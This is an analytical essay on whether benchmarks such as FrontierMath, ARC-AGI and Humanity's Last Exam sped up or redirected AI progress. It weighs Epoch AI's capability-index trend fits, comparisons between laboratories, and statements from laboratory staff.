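The best evidence that a benchmark changed a laboratory's work would be a document from the time of the decision, such as a plan that moves staff to a project because of the benchmark, or an order for training questions in its format. Statements by the people who made the decision would be the next best evidence, and outsiders' opinions would be much weaker. The work must also differ from what the laboratory was already doing. OpenAI's mathematical work in 2025 is weak evidence of FrontierMath's influence, because OpenAI's MathGen team was already teaching models competition mathematics in 2022.

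To show that a benchmark sped up AI progress, researchers would need evidence that skills it does not test also improved sooner than they otherwise would have. They cannot observe 2025 without FrontierMath, but they can compare the rate of progress before and after a benchmark appeared, laboratories with and without access to it, and famous benchmarks with less famous ones. These comparisons are all imperfect, but a large effect should show up in at least one of them.

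A rising score alone is not evidence of either, because a better model will also do better on a benchmark that nobody worked on. In August 2025 OpenAI released two small versions of GPT-5, nano and mini, on the same day. Epoch AI rated them at 138.8 and 142.0 on its Capabilities Index, and they solved 8% and 19% of FrontierMath's problems. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year on the index, so a 3-point improvement takes less than three months. At that level, a few months of ordinary progress can more than double a FrontierMath score.

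### How Epoch AI computes its index

A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress because models score near zero on it at first and near 100% a few years later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link many benchmarks together with one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units below it scores about 5%.

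A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that reproduce the known scores with the smallest errors. Epoch AI can therefore compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models took both models' benchmarks. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is arbitrary, and the organisation chose it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

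Epoch AI has a stake in the subject, since it built FrontierMath. Google DeepMind paid for the 2025 paper, and two of its five authors worked there.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 17 models that set new records on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to them, joined at a single date, and the best fit among 5,000 possible dates was 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8.3 points a year before then and about 15.5 afterwards. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

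The best estimate of when the speed-up began is two months before the launch of the ARC Prize, seven months before FrontierMath and nine months before Humanity's Last Exam. The interval around that estimate includes the ARC Prize's launch but ends before the other two tests came out, so neither of them can have started the speed-up.

April 2024 is probably too early, though. No reasoning model was on sale then, and even the end of the interval falls more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. The date is probably early because the method fits two lines that must meet, which cannot represent a sudden jump. A jump in September therefore pulls the bend back to an earlier date.

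A later Epoch AI analysis measures the jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. Extended backwards, the lines cross in February 2024, months before any company sold a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that separate lines best predicted later results, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others after the initial jump.

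The change therefore most likely came with reasoning models. The ARC Prize began three months before the first reasoning model was released, but OpenAI made its breakthrough with the method in 2023, so the prize cannot have caused that breakthrough.

### A steady line since September 2024

Epoch AI finds that the record has risen in a straight line since September 2024. FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 all appeared in that period. If any of them had greatly sped up general progress, the line should have become steeper.

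The record score did not visibly rise faster after the newer tests came out. It rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-5 came out five months after ARC-AGI-2 and one month after FrontierMath Tier 4. The close match between the two rates is partly luck, since a one-point change in the score at either end of a period changes its rate by more than a point a year.

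A modest effect could still be hidden in these figures. A benchmark that made progress 10% faster would add only 1.4 points a year, while individual records lie up to about 2 points from the trend line. Doubling the rate would add 14 points a year, which would be obvious.

The line is least useful for judging FrontierMath's effect, because it begins only two months before Epoch AI announced the benchmark. If FrontierMath sped up progress from the start, the 14 points a year already include that effect, and there is almost no earlier data on reasoning models for comparison. Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem, with four months of earlier data.

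If OpenAI's exclusive access to most of FrontierMath had helped it a great deal, its lead should have grown. When OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, it was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any competitor, which is more than six months of progress at the recent rate. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records after September 2024, but Google took the lead in March and November 2025, and Anthropic took it by less than a point in June 2026.

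Competitors were developing reasoning models over this period, so OpenAI's lead might have shrunk even if FrontierMath helped it. The comparison also covers general capability, not just mathematics. Still, it suggests that OpenAI gained less from access to FrontierMath than its competitors gained from reasoning models.

Progress may have sped up again in late 2026, as METR found at Anthropic. The website Globaia notes that METR used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index and got a higher figure than the company had published. AI itself probably accounts for most of the gain, so it would be hard to credit any of it to ARC-AGI-3 or the Erdős set.

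### What the index can hide

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the index, among them FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the first two versions of ARC-AGI, but not ARC-AGI-3. The 2025 paper included FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1, and averaged only about seven scores per model. A company that trained a model specifically for one of these tests could therefore raise the model's index value somewhat without improving anything else. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can lead it to overestimate some models.

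This bias would make the tests appear to speed up progress even if they did not. The line stayed straight despite the bias, which slightly strengthens the case that the tests had no large effect. But the bias weakens the other half of the timing test, since some of the 14 points a year may come from training aimed at the benchmarks in the index.

Redirection could also leave the index unchanged, because gains on some benchmarks and losses on others can cancel out. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an online analysis, uses four scales instead of one. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but score near chance on GPQA-type science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests.

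Changes in the speed of AI progress are also harder to see when a benchmark is close to saturated. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an online essay, uses a simplified version of the index in which a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies a capability of 161.6, with an uncertainty of 0.75 points, and a score of 95% implies 176, with an uncertainty of 4 points.

Detecting a change in speed is also error-prone. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no speed-up, it falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average. They treat a detection as a reason to look for other evidence. There is some for 2024, since Epoch AI also found that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began rising about 40% faster in October of that year.

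### Famous tests and less famous ones

If fame attracts effort, famous benchmarks should fall faster than equally hard ones that few people have heard of. Epoch AI's review of reasoning benchmarks from May 2026 and its work on capability trends allow a rough comparison:

| Benchmark | Released | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | above 90% within 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 97.6% after 14 months |
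| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 61.4% after 20 months |
| SimpleBench | October 2024 | close to the average human score after 18 months |
| GPQA | November 2023 | saturated within 30 months |
| WeirdML | January 2025 | steady gains, with no speed-up found by April 2026 |

SimpleBench consists of text questions that ordinary people answered better than the models available when it was released. It received less press coverage than Humanity's Last Exam, yet models have come closer to mastering it. GPQA is little known outside the field, although laboratories cite it constantly. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks generally saturate within one to three years, so models mastered ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath's Tier 4 near the fast end of the normal range.

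WeirdML gives the most support to the idea that laboratories make faster progress on what they train for. It requires a model to produce working code in five attempts, without outside tools. Of the four measures Epoch AI examined in 2026, it was the only one on which progress did not speed up with reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. It also warns that the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

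The other three measures were the capabilities index, METR's measure and a mathematics index built partly from FrontierMath. They focus heavily on mathematics and programming, which Epoch AI says laboratories have "explicitly targeted" and where a program can check the answers. But WeirdML also tests programming, so the difference is probably due more to how models must work on it than to how famous it is.

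The comparison is unreliable for several other reasons. The benchmarks started at different levels of difficulty, and errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam limit the score a model can reach. Google and OpenAI also had reasons to publicise the tests on which their models were improving, so progress on a benchmark may have made it famous, rather than its fame causing the progress. The table also contains no truly obscure tests, because Epoch AI prefers to track benchmarks that researchers already use widely, and nobody regularly runs new models on ignored ones.

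A better method would be to check whether a company's models do better on a particular test than their general ability predicts. Ho and colleagues did this for two other tests. Anthropic's models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies were optimising for different things. The same check on OpenAI's models and FrontierMath could show whether access to the test gave the company an advantage on it, although unusual strength in mathematics would produce the same result.

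### What people in the laboratories have said

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the best example of a public target setting a laboratory's priorities. Alex Wei told Sequoia Capital that in his first week at OpenAI, Noam Brown asked him when a model would win a gold medal. The ideas behind the winning model came together about six months before the 2025 contest. Wei proposed the project, and Brown said that colleagues agreed Wei should have the freedom to try. Their accounts deserve a lot of weight because both men made the decisions they describe, though they gave these accounts after the project had succeeded.

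The interview also shows how a benchmark could influence a laboratory's work without management ordering it. If researchers at OpenAI can choose their own projects, a test only has to interest one of them enough to propose a project. No laboratory researcher appears to have publicly described FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam or ARC-AGI as the reason for a project.

The next strongest evidence is OpenAI's disclosure that it trained o3 on 300 ARC-AGI puzzles. There is little reason to doubt it, because OpenAI knew what was in its training data and the admission made its result less impressive. The disclosure shows that the benchmark affected one model's training, but 300 puzzles are a tiny amount of training data. OpenAI's account of its poor ARC-AGI-3 score is also first-hand, but it describes work on the harness and no new training.

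The evidence from inside OpenAI on whether FrontierMath influenced its work is mixed. Ilge Akkaya, who wanted harder evaluations for the o1 team, was close to the work and had no benchmark to defend, but she spoke before FrontierMath came out. Nat McAleese's denial that FrontierMath data guided o1 or o3 is more specific, but his company's reputation was at stake and outsiders cannot check the claim.

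OpenAI's spending on the original FrontierMath problems, the fourth tier and *Open Problems* is better evidence than either statement. Paying three times shows that the company considered the tests useful, but not whether it wanted them to guide development or to publicise its results.

The only direct claim about Humanity's Last Exam's effect on research is Summer Yue's description of it as a roadmap, and she worked for one of its builders, not for a laboratory that used it. ARC Prize's report that start-ups had changed their priorities has the same weakness, since ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI. Contestants' published methods are better evidence because outsiders can examine them.

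The table sets out the evidence for each test. ARC-AGI has the clearest link to new work, mostly by contestants and small companies.

| Test | Work under way before it | Work that appeared after it | Best evidence of a link | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (prize launched June 2024) | OpenAI's reasoning method; Jack Cole's puzzle-specific training | refinement loops and tiny puzzle models; o3's training on 300 puzzles; OpenAI's harness work | contestants' published code; OpenAI's own disclosures | large models' gains came from reasoning methods developed on mathematics |
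| FrontierMath (November 2024) | MathGen and o1 at OpenAI; AlphaProof at Google DeepMind | olympiad gold medals; proofs of open problems; near-perfect Tier 4 scores | OpenAI's repeated purchases and its access to most solutions | older mathematical goals; general progress in reasoning |
| Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) | reasoning models already improving in mathematics and science | prominent scores in most launch tables | companies' choice to publicise the scores | companies choose which scores to publish after finishing a model |
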